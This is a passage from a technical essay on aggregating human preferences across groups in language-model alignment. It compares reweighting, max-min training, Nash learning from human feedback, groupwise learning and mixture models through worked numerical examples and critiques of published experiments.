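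The developer must also decide what share each group should have. Ueda and colleagues aim for equal numbers from each group, whatever the groups' sizes. With equal weights, support for x in the running example falls to 29.2%, and x could win only if A's weight exceeded 85.7%. The choice matters more in the earlier version with a third answer, z. There, x narrowly wins the Borda count when A's weight is 60%, but y wins if that weight drops below 57.1% (own calculation).

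### What the correction misses

Suppose that A supplies its proper 60% of the comparisons, but 90% of the sampled members of A come from A1. The measured average for A is then 0.90 instead of 0.583, and the corrected support for x is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.54,

against a true figure of 0.35. Answer x therefore wins. Each group's share already matches its mass, so the weights are all 1 and the correction changes nothing.

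The proof by Ueda and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the sampled voters are typical of their group. Their experiment didn't test it either, because they sampled at random. They took 18,528 Moral Machine judgments by 1,853 people on whether a driverless car should save male or female characters. Men and women didn't differ, so the researchers changed some answers to make people favour their own gender, then kept only a random sample of the women's judgments. Weighted voting came closest to the balanced result at every strength of this artificial bias. But a random sample of women is typical of the women it comes from, whereas people who volunteer to rate chatbot answers may be unlike others with the same label.

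Reweighting can even make a good estimate worse. Suppose A supplies 40% of the comparisons instead of 60%, and 90% of these come from A1. The uncorrected support for x is 0.40 × 0.90, or 36%, which is almost exactly right because the shortage of voters from A happens to offset the excess of A1 members among them. Correcting A's share raises the estimate to 54% and changes the winner (own calculation). A label that separated A1 from A2 would solve the problem if the developer also knew how common each subgroup is.

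### Letting each group vote as a block

A developer could also count each group's whole population share as votes for the answer most of its members want. Group A then casts 0.60 for x, which includes the 0.25 from A2, whose members don't want x. Group B casts 0.40 for y, so x wins against the wishes of 65% of the population.

A bare majority of A, just over 30% of the population, would be enough for x to win with even fewer supporters. With many groups of equal size, an answer can win with the support of just over 25% of the population if it has a bare majority in just over half of the groups (own calculation).

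This rule can influence a model without anyone explicitly choosing it. Ramesh and colleagues built training data from a survey that reports the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. Like Zhao and colleagues, they always treated a group's most popular answer as the preferred one, so a country that splits 51 to 49 produces the same kind of training pair as one that splits 95 to 5. Reweighting countries after this step cannot restore the preferences of the 49%.

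### Helping the worst-off group

The max-min rule chooses the outcome whose worst-off group does best. It follows the egalitarian idea that a society should maximise the welfare of its least fortunate members. To apply it to x and y, suppose that a model gives x with probability p, and that a fraction m of a group wants x. The fraction of the group that gets what it wants is, on average,

½ + (2m − 1)(p − ½).

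When p is ½, this is 50% for every group. If one group leans towards x and another towards y, any other p puts one of them below 50%, so the max-min rule tosses a coin. If all the groups lean towards the same answer, the rule always gives that answer.

The table compares the results for the running example (own calculation).

| Rule | Chance of x | A satisfied | B satisfied | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
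| Majority of the mass-weighted average | 0% | 41.7% | 100% | 65% |
| Block vote by group | 100% | 58.3% | 0% | 35% |
| Max-min over labels | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lottery in proportion to the population | 35% | 47.5% | 65% | 54.5% |

Compared with always giving y, max-min raises A's result by 8.3 points and lowers B's by 50. The size of a group and the strength of its lean make no difference. If 99% of people belonged to a group that unanimously wanted y, and the other 1% to a group that leaned towards x by 51 to 49, the model would still toss a coin. The small group's satisfaction would rise by one point, and the large group's would fall from 100% to 50% (own calculation).

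Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a max-min objective may be "overly conservative" and suggest mixing it with the average. If the developer in the running example maximises a weighted sum of the worst group's satisfaction and everyone's average, the model always gives y until the weight on the worst group reaches 64.3%, then switches straight to a coin toss with no gradual compromise in between (own calculation).

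The approach in the last row of the table needs no labels, because it gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who want it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops a training method with this aim and infers from the comparisons which population shares are possible. A setting in the method moves the result from proportionality towards the answer that beats every other in a majority vote.

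Max-min is more attractive when a good compromise exists. Suppose a third reply, which mentions both faith and the healing effect of time, gives everyone a utility of 0.6. Always giving y still has the highest average utility, 0.65, but the max-min rule picks the compromise. This raises A's utility from 0.417 to 0.60 and lowers the average by only 0.05 (own calculation).

### Training for the lowest reward

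Chakraborty and colleagues turned the rule into a training procedure in 2024:

1. Sort the voters into groups. The researchers did this from the voters' choices, but a developer with labels can use those.
2. Fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons.
3. Let the current language model answer some prompts, and calculate each group's average reward for the answers.
4. Train the language model briefly to raise the lowest of these averages, with the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model.
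5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

Suppose the rewards are the utilities of the running example and the model initially gives y in 95% of replies. A's average is then 0.425 and B's is 0.95, so training increases the share of x until both averages are 0.50. If x becomes any more common, B is the worst-off group and training reduces the share of x (own calculation, ignoring the penalty).

Step 3 is difficult because real comparisons don't reveal these utilities, and a group's reward fits the comparisons equally well if a constant is added to it. Adding 1 to both of A's scores makes B look worse off at every lottery, so the model always gives y, while subtracting 1 makes A look worse off, so the model always gives x (own calculation). *SharedRep-RLHF* avoids the ambiguity by assuming every reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no free constant. This assumption sets a common zero for the calculation,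 but it isn't evidence about which group is worse off.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested their method on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This case favours compromise because the two preferences are easy to satisfy together.

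In larger tests, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. When the two groups had equal numbers of annotators, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group had ten times as many annotators as the second, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, on three pairs of groups. They measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the original model's. The smaller group's win rates were 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6% with max-min training, but about 45% with a single reward trained at a ratio of 10 to 1.

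That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the max-min models appear to have learned their rewards from equal numbers of annotators in each group. Compared with a single reward trained on equal numbers, they led by 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points for the same groups. Much of the apparent benefit could therefore come from balanced data rather than the max-min rule. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points (own calculation).

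### Training for the highest loss

Group robust preference optimisation, the 2024 method of Ramesh and colleagues, needs no separate reward models. It applies the DPO loss to each group and tries to make the largest group loss as small as possible:

1. Draw a group in proportion to its number of comparisons, and then one comparison from that group.
2. Calculate the model's loss on this comparison, and multiply the group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss.
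3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Adjust the language model to reduce the loss on the comparison, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Steps 2 and 4 also compensate for group size, so that a small group doesn't suffer from appearing less often.

A high loss can mean that the model serves a group badly or that the group's members disagree. Suppose everyone in group B prefers y, and B shares one reward with group C, which is split evenly between x and y. C's loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the two answers have equal scores. B's loss is the same at that point. Scoring y higher would lower B's loss but raise C's. Minimising the largest loss therefore leaves the scores equal, and a model that started at fifty-fifty stays there, so B gets y only half the time. Always giving y would satisfy all of B without lowering C's average satisfaction, because half of C is satisfied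 whichever answer the model gives (own calculation).

Brodkey and colleagues point out this difference in objectives when they compare their approach with group robust optimisation. Limiting the largest training loss doesn't guarantee that each group does nearly as well as it could under its own best lottery.

In simulations with two groups, Ramesh and colleagues compared their new method with weighting each group's comparisons by the inverse of its size. When the groups differed only in size, this weighting came fairly close to the new method. When the groups were the same size but had different distributions of answers, the weighting had no effect because the weights were equal, while the new method still reduced the worst group's loss.

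They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model, on the survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method raised accuracy for the worst-performing country and narrowed the gaps between countries. It gave extra weight to groups 2 and 5, which the untuned model already handled poorly. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data, so a group can be the worst off without being small. But the prompts named the country, so the trained model could give each country different answers. The researchers found no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups have similar amounts of data and are similarly hard to learn.

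Equal results between groups aren't necessarily good. *APPA* (2026) compares three ways of combining group rewards, using an index of equality between groups and the score of the worst-off group. Before preference training, the models scored about 0.94 for equality on one task, but their worst-off group scored only 0.66 to 0.72. The paper's method, which adapts to the groups during training, reached about 1.00 for equality and 0.81 to 0.84 for the worst-off group. On a harder task, training for the lowest-scoring group produced fairly equal results, but the worst-off group consistently scored lower than it did with the adaptive method.

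### When the worst-off group is small

Max-min training protects a group only if the developer can estimate what the group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF*, a 2026 conference paper, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. The minority's score approached the majority's only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Below that, the model was trained on a poor estimate of the minority's reward. The usual error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Other things being equal, the bound for a reward model fitted to a group with 1% of the data is therefore ten times the bound for one fitted to all the data (own calculation).

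The proposed method learns from all voters which features of an answer matter to people, and from each group only how much weight that group gives each feature. If everyone values correct answers, for example, the model can learn to recognise correctness from the majority's comparisons, and needs the minority's few comparisons only to learn how much correctness matters to them. The method also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated rewards before applying the max-min rule.

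The researchers tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority weighted brevity 30% and positive sentiment 70%. For mathematics, the majority weighted brevity 80% and correctness 20%, while the minority weighted correctness 20% and teaching through questions 80%. The table shows the minority's average score. A max-min model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

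| Minority's share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, it did worse than plain max-min training when the minority's share was 15% or 20%. A likely reason is that shared features restrict what the model can learn about a group, which matters more once the group has enough data for its own reward model.

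In the mathematics test, plain max-min training scored better with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, which a shortage of data can't explain. The differences are much larger than the reported margins of error, which are at most 0.004 for mathematics, so results probably vary between training runs by more than those margins. In both experiments, the majority and minority also shared a goal, which favours a method designed to find shared features.

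### A minority spread across groups

Better estimates of A's average wouldn't help A2, because the max-min rule uses only group averages. A variant of the running example, in which B splits 60 to 40 in favour of x and A is unchanged, shows how much these averages can hide. Now 59% of the population wants x (35% in A and 24% in B), and 41% wants y (25% in A and 16% in B).

Most members of both groups prefer x, so the max-min rule always chooses x. This satisfies 58.3% of A and 60% of B, and no other lottery does better for the worse-off group. The 41% of people overall who want y never get it. Mass-weighted averaging with majority rule also always chooses x, as does block voting, so protecting the worst-off label makes no difference here (own calculation).

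In the original example, the minority that wanted x was smaller, at 35%, but the max-min rule gave it x half the time because its members all belonged to group A and made up most of that group. A minority of almost half the population can get nothing under max-min if it isn't a majority within any labelled group.

The outcome therefore depends on which labels the developer collected. Suppose another label splits the same population into two halves, with 75% support for x in one and 43% in the other. Most of the second half prefers y, so max-min over this label gives x and y equal chances. No one's preferences have changed, but the 41% who want y now get it half the time instead of never (own calculation).

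The experiments with max-min training provide little evidence about this problem, because they represent each group by a single standard. GPT-4's simulated annotators followed one set of preferences per group, *SharedRep-RLHF* scored each group with one formula, and Ramesh and colleagues reduced each country to its most popular answers. In the changed example, a developer who checked satisfaction by label would find a gap of only 1.7 points between A and B.

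## Giving each labelled group its own answers

A developer who knows users' labels while the model is in use no longer has to give everyone the same lottery. In the running example, the obvious policy gives x to A and y to B. B loses nothing and most people in A now get what they want, so the share of satisfied people rises from 65% to 75%.

The gain of 10 points is a net figure: A1, which makes up 35% of the population, now gets the answer it wants, while A2, which makes up 25%, no longer does. When everyone got y, A2 benefited from agreeing with B, but now its label separates it from B. If members of A2 cared more than 1.4 times as much as members of A1, the change would lower average utility (own calculation).

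### What comparisons reveal about utility

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility a developer can lose by learning only from comparisons. Distortion is the average utility of the best fixed lottery, the one somebody who knew everyone's utilities would choose, divided by the average utility of the learned lottery. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people get half the average utility they could have had. Brodkey and colleagues also calculate distortion for each group separately, using the group's own best fixed lottery. For the running example, this gives the following figures (own calculation).

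| Policy | People satisfied | Distortion, A | Distortion, B | Distortion, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y for everyone | 65% | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coin toss for everyone | 50% | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| x for A, y for B | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Giving x to A and y to B has a distortion below 1 for the whole population because a fixed lottery must treat A and B the same.

A learner can't calculate these figures if people always pick the answer they prefer, because such choices don't reveal utilities. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that each voter follows their own Bradley–Terry model, so people with weak preferences choose less consistently. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a voter picks x over y with probability σ(β × (utility of x − utility of y)), where β sets how reliable choices are. If voters pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99% of the time, β is about 4.6.

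Even then, comparisons can fail to reveal which answer is best. Suppose one of many answers is special. For 18.7% of voters, it is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. For the remaining 81.3%, it is worth nothing and each of the others is worth 0.1. The small group picks the special answer over another answer 99% of the time. The large group only weakly prefers the others, so it still picks the special answer 38.7% of the time. Overall, the special answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between two ordinary answers also split evenly, because no voter prefers one to the other.

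The votes therefore split evenly in every comparison, whichever answer is special. The learner can only guess, and with many answers it will almost always guess an ordinary one. The special answer has an average utility of 0.187 and the others 0.081, so the distortion is about 2.3 (own calculation, based on the proof by Gölz and colleagues). As the large group's stake shrinks towards zero, with the group sizes adjusted to keep the votes even, the distortion rises to 2.34. Adding voters would not help, though more comparisons per voter might, because a learner could notice that the same people keep choosing the special answer. However, Gölz and colleagues show that many standard voting rules have the same limit even then.

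### Nash learning from human feedback

No method that uses one comparison per voter can guarantee a distortion below 2.34 at this level of reliability. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It treats training as a game between two lotteries over answers, in which a random voter chooses between one answer drawn from each. It looks for a lottery that wins at least half the time against every opponent. Such a lottery always exists, because the game is symmetric and one side's gain is the other's loss.

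This method gave blue in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment on favourite colours. In the running example it gives y to everyone, because y beats x with 65% of the votes. It still gives y when the answer z is added, because y beats z by the same margin. Ordinary reward fitting switched to x when z was added.

The proof of the guarantee is short. The lottery with the highest average utility is one of the possible opponents, so the Nash lottery wins at least half the time against it. It remains to convert wins into utility. When β is 4.6, a very small difference in utility changes the chance of winning at a rate of 1.15 per unit of utility, but the largest possible difference, from 0 to 1, changes it by only 0.49. Weak preferences therefore count up to 1.15/0.49, or 2.34, times as much per unit as strong ones. An opponent with more than 2.34 times the average utility of the Nash lottery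 would have to win more than half of the comparisons, and no opponent does. For any β, the guarantee is

distortion ≤ (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This grows roughly like β/2, so the guarantee disappears when voters always pick the answer they prefer.

Ordinary RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues show that if training may move any distance from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the Nash figure, or 5.5 when β is 4.6 (own calculation). If training must stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Their example of this depends on voters mostly comparing answers with one that the starting model hardly ever gives.

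Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, argue that this mismatch is the real cause of the exponential loss. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps the fitted rewards. Its distortion grows only in proportion to β when the compared answers come from the starting model. The best possible guarantee grows at the same rate, though perhaps with a smaller constant. Nash learning's main advantage is therefore that its guarantee holds however the developer chose the answers to compare.

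Both papers are about the average over the whole population. In the running example, Nash learning gives y to everyone, and its distortion is 1 for the population as a whole but 1.40 for group A.

### When groups overlap

If every user belongs to exactly one group, the developer can apply Nash learning to each group's comparisons, which gives x to A and y to B. But real users have several labels. Someone who is over 45 and works from home belongs to both groups but can receive only one lottery. A separate lottery for every combination of labels would solve this but would split the data into many small pieces.

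The method of Brodkey and colleagues, which they call Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, keeps one specialist for each group. A specialist consists of a lottery and a weight. Training handles one voter at a time:

1. Find the specialists for all the groups that the voter belongs to, and mix their lotteries according to their weights. This mixture is the current policy for that voter.
2. Ask the voter to compare two answers.
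3. Give the winner a positive score in proportion to the mixture's probability of giving the loser. Give the loser a negative score in proportion to the mixture's probability of giving the winner.
4. Raise the weight of each of these specialists whose lottery has a positive average score, and lower the weight of those with a negative one.
5. Shift the lotteries of all these specialists towards the winner, without letting them move too far from the starting model. Leave the other specialists unchanged.

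The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds, so new users only need to have labels and don't have to compare anything.

Suppose the specialist for people over 45 gives x 80% of the time, the specialist for people who work from home gives it 40% of the time, and the two have equal weights. A voter who belongs to both groups would get x 60% of the time. If this voter picks x over y, then x scores 0.4 and y scores −0.6. The over-45 specialist averages 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.20, and the work-from-home specialist averages −0.20. The over-45 specialist therefore gains weight, the other loses weight, and both become more likely to give x (own calculation, assuming equal learning rates). The mixture's average score is always zero, so a specialist gains weight only when it does better than the mixture.

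The weights prevent any specialist from doing much better than the policy within its own group, and the shifts in step 5 prevent any fixed lottery from doing much better than the specialist. So with enough comparisons, no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than a small margin, on average, in any named group. If voters follow individual Bradley–Terry models, each group's distortion then has the same upper limit that Nash learning achieves for the whole population (for example, 2.34 when β is 4.6).

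In the worst case, labels can't improve on this limit. Brodkey and colleagues return to the example with a special answer and suppose that the labels are unrelated to people's preferences. Each group's comparisons then look like coin tosses, just as the whole population's did, and a policy that varies with the labels does no better on average than a fixed lottery. This holds even if the learner has unlimited data and chooses which pairs to ask about.

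A guarantee for every group doesn't always hold for the whole population. Suppose everyone wants x, and the population has three equal parts. One group contains the first and second parts, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives x only to the second part satisfies half of each group, for a distortion of 2, but only a third of the population, for a distortion of 3, because the second part is counted in both groups. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the developer name the whole population as one of the groups.

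### Disagreement within a group

Labels are more useful when people who share one want the same thing. To measure how far a group is from this, Brodkey and colleagues take members' average utility if each received their favourite answer, and subtract their average utility under the group's best fixed lottery. Part of the difference can come from the requirement to stay close to the starting model. They call the rest disagreement within the group. It is 0.417 for A (1 − 0.583) and zero for B (own calculation).

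They prove a second guarantee that depends on this quantity. When there is no limit on the distance from the starting model and sampling error is negligible,

group's utility ≥ utility of its best fixed lottery − (c − 1) × disagreement,

where c is the general limit on distortion. For B, this promises a utility of 1, the best possible result. For A, with c at 2.34, it promises only 0.02, which is less than the 0.25 that follows from the general limit. When every utility is 0 or 1, the second guarantee is the better one only if more than about 70% of the group share a favourite (own calculation).

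Both figures for A are worst cases. With enough data, the method would give x to A, which has a utility of 0.583 and a distortion of 1. The policy then matches the best fixed lottery for A, but A2 still never gets the answer it wants, so a distortion of 1 doesn't mean that all of a group's members are satisfied.

The developer can't calculate this disagreement from one comparison per voter. The same votes could come from a group whose members all waver but slightly prefer x, and that group's disagreement would be zero.

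### Two experiments

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people tasted four coffees and rated each from 1 to 5. They treated the ratings as utilities so they could measure how well each policy served people. The learner received only group memberships and one simulated comparison per person, in which the coffee with the higher rating won. The researchers set aside 375 respondents to help choose the groups and repeatedly split the remaining 3,369 into training and test sets.

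The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, people with children and people who work from home. Each lottery had to stay fairly close to equal chances for all four coffees, which kept the probability of any one coffee below about 73% (own calculation).

The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the groupwise method and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Roughly speaking, the worst-off group got 93% of the utility of its best fixed lottery instead of 78% (own calculation). For the population as a whole, the distortion was 0.992 with the groupwise method and 1.005 with Nash learning, so the average person gained very little. The benefit went mainly to older people, women and people with less expertise, whose preferences differed most from the majority's.

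Serving each coffee with equal probability gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12, which was better than Nash learning. Learning from everyone's comparisons had raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups. When lotteries were allowed to move further from equal chances, Nash learning did worse for the worst-off group and the groupwise method did better.

In the second experiment, the ratings came from a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of people. It rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas, which differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The researchers combined these ratings into artificial respondents and tested the methods on 1,497 of them. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 with the groupwise method and 1.36 with Nash learning. Equal chances did much worse here, at 1.74, partly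 because two of the six answers were false.

These results show that group labels can help when they are related to preferences, but the researchers chose the groups partly for that relationship. In both studies they looked for groups that disagreed with the population, and they had explored the coffee data before setting aside the sample for choosing groups. In the second study, the language model's instructions stated the attributes that defined the groups, including whether a persona enjoyed expressive or direct writing. Demographic labels, which often predict individual preferences poorly, might help much less.

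The size of the improvement also depends on treating the lowest rating as a utility of zero. If a group's best lottery is worth 0.4 and the learned one 0.2, the distortion is 2, but adding 0.5 to every utility reduces it to 1.29 without changing anyone's preferences (own calculation). Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge making this assumption and not comparing their method with others that use group labels. One such method, max-min training, would have been a more demanding comparison than methods that ignore labels. The reported distortions also don't show how well the policy served people who disagreed with others in their group.

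### Fair on every attribute, unfair on their combinations

A policy can treat every named group well and still fail people with a particular combination of labels. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Half of a population is Black and half White, and half of each race are men. A model approves every Black man and every White woman, and rejects every Black woman and every White man. It approves 50% of men, of women, of Black people and of White people, so it looks fair when race and gender are checked separately.

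The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose that a population divides evenly by age and by place of residence:

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Young | all want x | all want y |
| Old | all want y | all want x |

If the developer names four groups (young, old, urban and rural), each splits evenly between x and y. Any fixed lottery satisfies half of each group, so always giving x has a distortion of 1 for all four, even though half of the population never gets what it wants. If the developer instead names the four combinations, such as young urban people, the model can satisfy everyone, because all the members of a combination want the same answer (own calculation). The guarantee of Brodkey and colleagues covers only the groups that the developer names, not unnamed combinations of them.

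Kearns and colleagues report that standard methods cause similar problems on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a 2019 follow-up study in which common methods for making models fair often met their targets for each attribute while substantially violating them for combinations of attributes. These studies concern models that classify people, so they don't show how often the problem arises when models learn preferences.

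No imperfect model can be fair to every possible set of people, because it is unfair to the set it fails. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only sets that a reasonably simple rule can define from recorded attributes. Checking all of these can still take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, but they found that ordinary learning methods worked well as a shortcut. In their test, one model predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high crime rates. Another searched for sets of communities, defined by 18 mostly racial attributes, in which the first model raised unusually many or few false alarms. The first model then adjusted, and the process repeated. The resulting models made useful predictions and had roughly equal false-alarm rates across the sets the search could find.

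In the running example, no such search could find A2, because nothing on record distinguishes its members from those of A1. When A gets x and B gets y, the policy fails exactly the people in A2.

### The cost of finer labels

Recording more attributes might separate A1 from A2. Suppose a new label divides A into two halves. One contains most of A1 (25% of the population) and a little of A2 (5%), and the other contains the rest of A1 (10%) and most of A2 (20%). Giving x to the first half and y to everyone else satisfies 85% of the population instead of 75%. A label that separated A1 and A2 completely would raise the share satisfied to 100%, and a label unrelated to preferences would leave it at 75% (own calculation).

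When data is limited, splitting a group by an unrelated label makes errors more likely. With 101 comparisons from A, the majority is wrong less than 5% of the time. If four unrelated labels divide A into groups with about 25 comparisons each, the majority in each group is wrong about 20% of the time (own calculation).

K yes-or-no attributes can create up to 2^K combinations. The table shows how many voters a developer would need for an average of 400 per combination, enough to estimate a group average to within about 5 percentage points (own calculation).

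| Attributes | Combinations | Average mass of each | Voters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 800 |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 3,200 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 12,800 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 409,600 |

Many attributes don't divide people evenly, so the rarest combinations would have far fewer than 400 voters.

The groupwise method reduces this cost by letting groups overlap. Each voter's comparison updates the specialists for all of the voter's groups, so ten attributes that each cover half the population still supply every specialist with half of the data. The guaranteed limit on the margin by which a fixed lottery can beat the policy in a group is

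8√q + 8q, where q = R × H / (T × p).

T is the number of comparisons and p is the group's mass. With m answers, R is m(m − 1)/2 if the developer picks pairs at random, but only m − 1 if one answer in each pair comes from the current policy. H depends partly on the number of groups, but grows only logarithmically with it. Going from ten groups to a thousand less than doubles the comparisons needed if the smallest group stays the same size. A group's mass matters much more, because halving it doubles the comparisons needed for the same guarantee.

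In the running example, guaranteeing a margin of at most 0.10 with 95% confidence takes about 84,000 comparisons for A and 126,000 for B. An additional group with 1% of the population would need about 5.7 million (own calculation). These figures are very cautious, since fewer than 400 votes from A would be enough to estimate its margin to within 0.10. The method worked well in the coffee study, but the guarantee wasn't useful there, because the formula gives a limit of about 2.6 for people aged 45 or over and a margin can never be larger than 1 (own calculation).

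Because groups may overlap, a developer can list the broad groups and only those combinations that are large enough to learn about and likely to differ. But someone has to suspect a difference before training, and A2 gains nothing unless the developer has recorded an attribute that helps distinguish it from A1.

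## Detecting and representing subgroups without labels

A developer without an attribute that separates A1 from A2 can still look for A2 in the voters' answers. This works only if each voter answers more than one question, or a single, more informative question.

### Asking the same question twice

A group may split evenly between x and y because half its members always want x and half always want y, or because everyone is indifferent and tosses a coin. The developer can't tell which by asking each person once. If the developer asks everyone the same question twice, half of the divided group chooses x both times and half chooses y both times. In the indifferent group, a quarter choose x both times, a quarter choose y both times, and half change their answer.

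The difference remains when people are sometimes careless. If members of the divided group answer wrongly by mistake 10% of the time, independently each time, 41% choose x twice, 41% choose y twice and 18% change their answer (own calculation).

In general, the share of people who choose x twice is

m² + v,

where m is the share who choose x on a single question, and v is the variance, across people, of each person's own chance of choosing x. A second answer therefore lets the developer measure lasting disagreement. The three possible make-ups of group A, which looked identical with one answer per person, now differ (own calculation).

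| Possible make-up of A | Chooses x once | Chooses x twice | Changes answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.3% always want x, 41.7% always want y | 58.3% | 58.3% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers and picks x 58.3% of the time | 58.3% | 34.0% | 48.6% |
| 16.7% always want x, 83.3% have no preference | 58.3% | 37.5% | 41.7% |

The firm split is clear almost immediately, but telling the other two apart takes about 550 voters if the developer accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction (own calculation).

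All of this depends on the errors in a voter's repeated answers being independent. If voters remember their first answer and repeat it, an indifferent group will look divided. To reduce this effect, a developer can wait before asking again and swap the order of the options, but after a long wait some people will have changed their minds.

Two answers per person also reveal only the average and spread of preferences in a group. Suppose a quarter of one group always choose x, a quarter always choose y and the rest choose at random with equal odds. In another group, half choose x 85.4% of the time and half choose it 14.6% of the time. The two groups give the same results when each person answers two or three questions, and differ only when each answers at least four (own calculation). Even a developer who knows the make-up of A well can't tell which subgroup a new user belongs to, because that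 user hasn't answered any questions yet.

### One choice among three

Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also reveal subgroups, even if each person answers only once. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study voters who each have a preference vector and follow a Bradley–Terry model. They ask whether a learner with data from unlimited voters could work out how the vectors vary across the population.

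A learner can't identify subgroups from only one comparison of two answers per voter. If half of the voters have one preference vector and the other half have its exact opposite, voters split evenly on every pair of answers. Any other vector and its opposite produce the same even split, so the learner can't tell which vectors the voters have.

Asking voters to choose among three options can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose answers differ only in length, and half of the voters give long, medium and short answers scores of 2, 0 and −2, while the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Voters still split evenly on every pair. But if each voter picks the best of the three, only 11.7% pick the medium answer, because neither half scores it highest. In an indifferent population, 33.3% would pick it (own calculation).

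Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues. The theorem assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, that these features vary enough between answers, and that voters' preferences are unrelated to which answers they see. The last assumption is doubtful when people's preferences influence the prompts they write.

The negative result applies only when each voter gives a single comparison. Two comparisons from each voter would be enough to reveal the two opposed halves. To recover one person's whole preference vector, the developer needs many varied pairwise comparisons from that person, and the number needed grows with the number of features.

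### When the average reward can be learned

A developer might want only the answer with the highest average reward and not care who belongs to which subgroup. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives a reason to aim for the average. Comparisons determine each type's reward only up to an added constant, so a rule for combining the types' rewards should rank answers the same way whatever the constants are. Under mild conditions, only a weighted average does this. The max-min rule does not, because changing the constants can change which type has the lowest reward.

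However, they prove that even when people with weak preferences choose less consistently, anonymous comparisons still can't reveal which answer has the highest average reward. One of their arguments uses a population in which most people are indifferent. If everyone prefers y to x by 1 point of reward, y gets 73% of the votes. If instead 1% of people prefer y by 100 points and the rest have no preference, the average gap is still 1, but y gets only 50.5% of the votes (own calculation). Concentrating the same average gap in even fewer people brings the vote arbitrarily close to 50%, whichever answer has the higher average, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough.

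Shirali and colleagues also use two answers from the same person, in their case to estimate how much the reward gap varies across people. Their formula is based on the same difference as before, the share who choose an answer twice minus the square of the share who choose it once. They then correct the DPO loss for this variance. Suppose half of a population prefers y by 4 points and the other half has no preference. The average gap is 2, but an ordinary fit gives 1.05. The correction gives 2.11 when it uses the true variance (own calculation).

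The correction is an approximation. With only two answers and a variance below 4, it widens the gap between them but doesn't change their order in the vote (own calculation). If a minority loses the vote, its answer therefore still ranks second, even if its preferences are moderately stronger. The variance measures how far apart people are, but not which side cares more.

If the developer can ask one person of every type about every pair, it can learn the average reward across types exactly, but doing so by training the language model directly discards data. When all the types choose the same answer, the odds that it is y rather than x depend only on the sum of their reward gaps. Shirali and colleagues build a training loss from these unanimous cases. They also prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the best policy must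 ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. If ten types each choose at random, they agree on average once in 512 comparisons (own calculation). Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them avoids this restriction but requires more computation and storage.

### Estimating hidden types

A mixture model assumes that the population consists of a few hidden types, and estimates what each type wants and how common it is. Chidambaram and colleagues use one copy of a language model per type:

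1. Start with types of equal size and a first guess at which voters belong together.
2. For each voter, calculate the probability of belonging to each type from how well each copy predicts that voter's choices.
3. Train each copy with DPO on everyone's choices, giving more weight to voters who probably belong to its type, and update the sizes of the types.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
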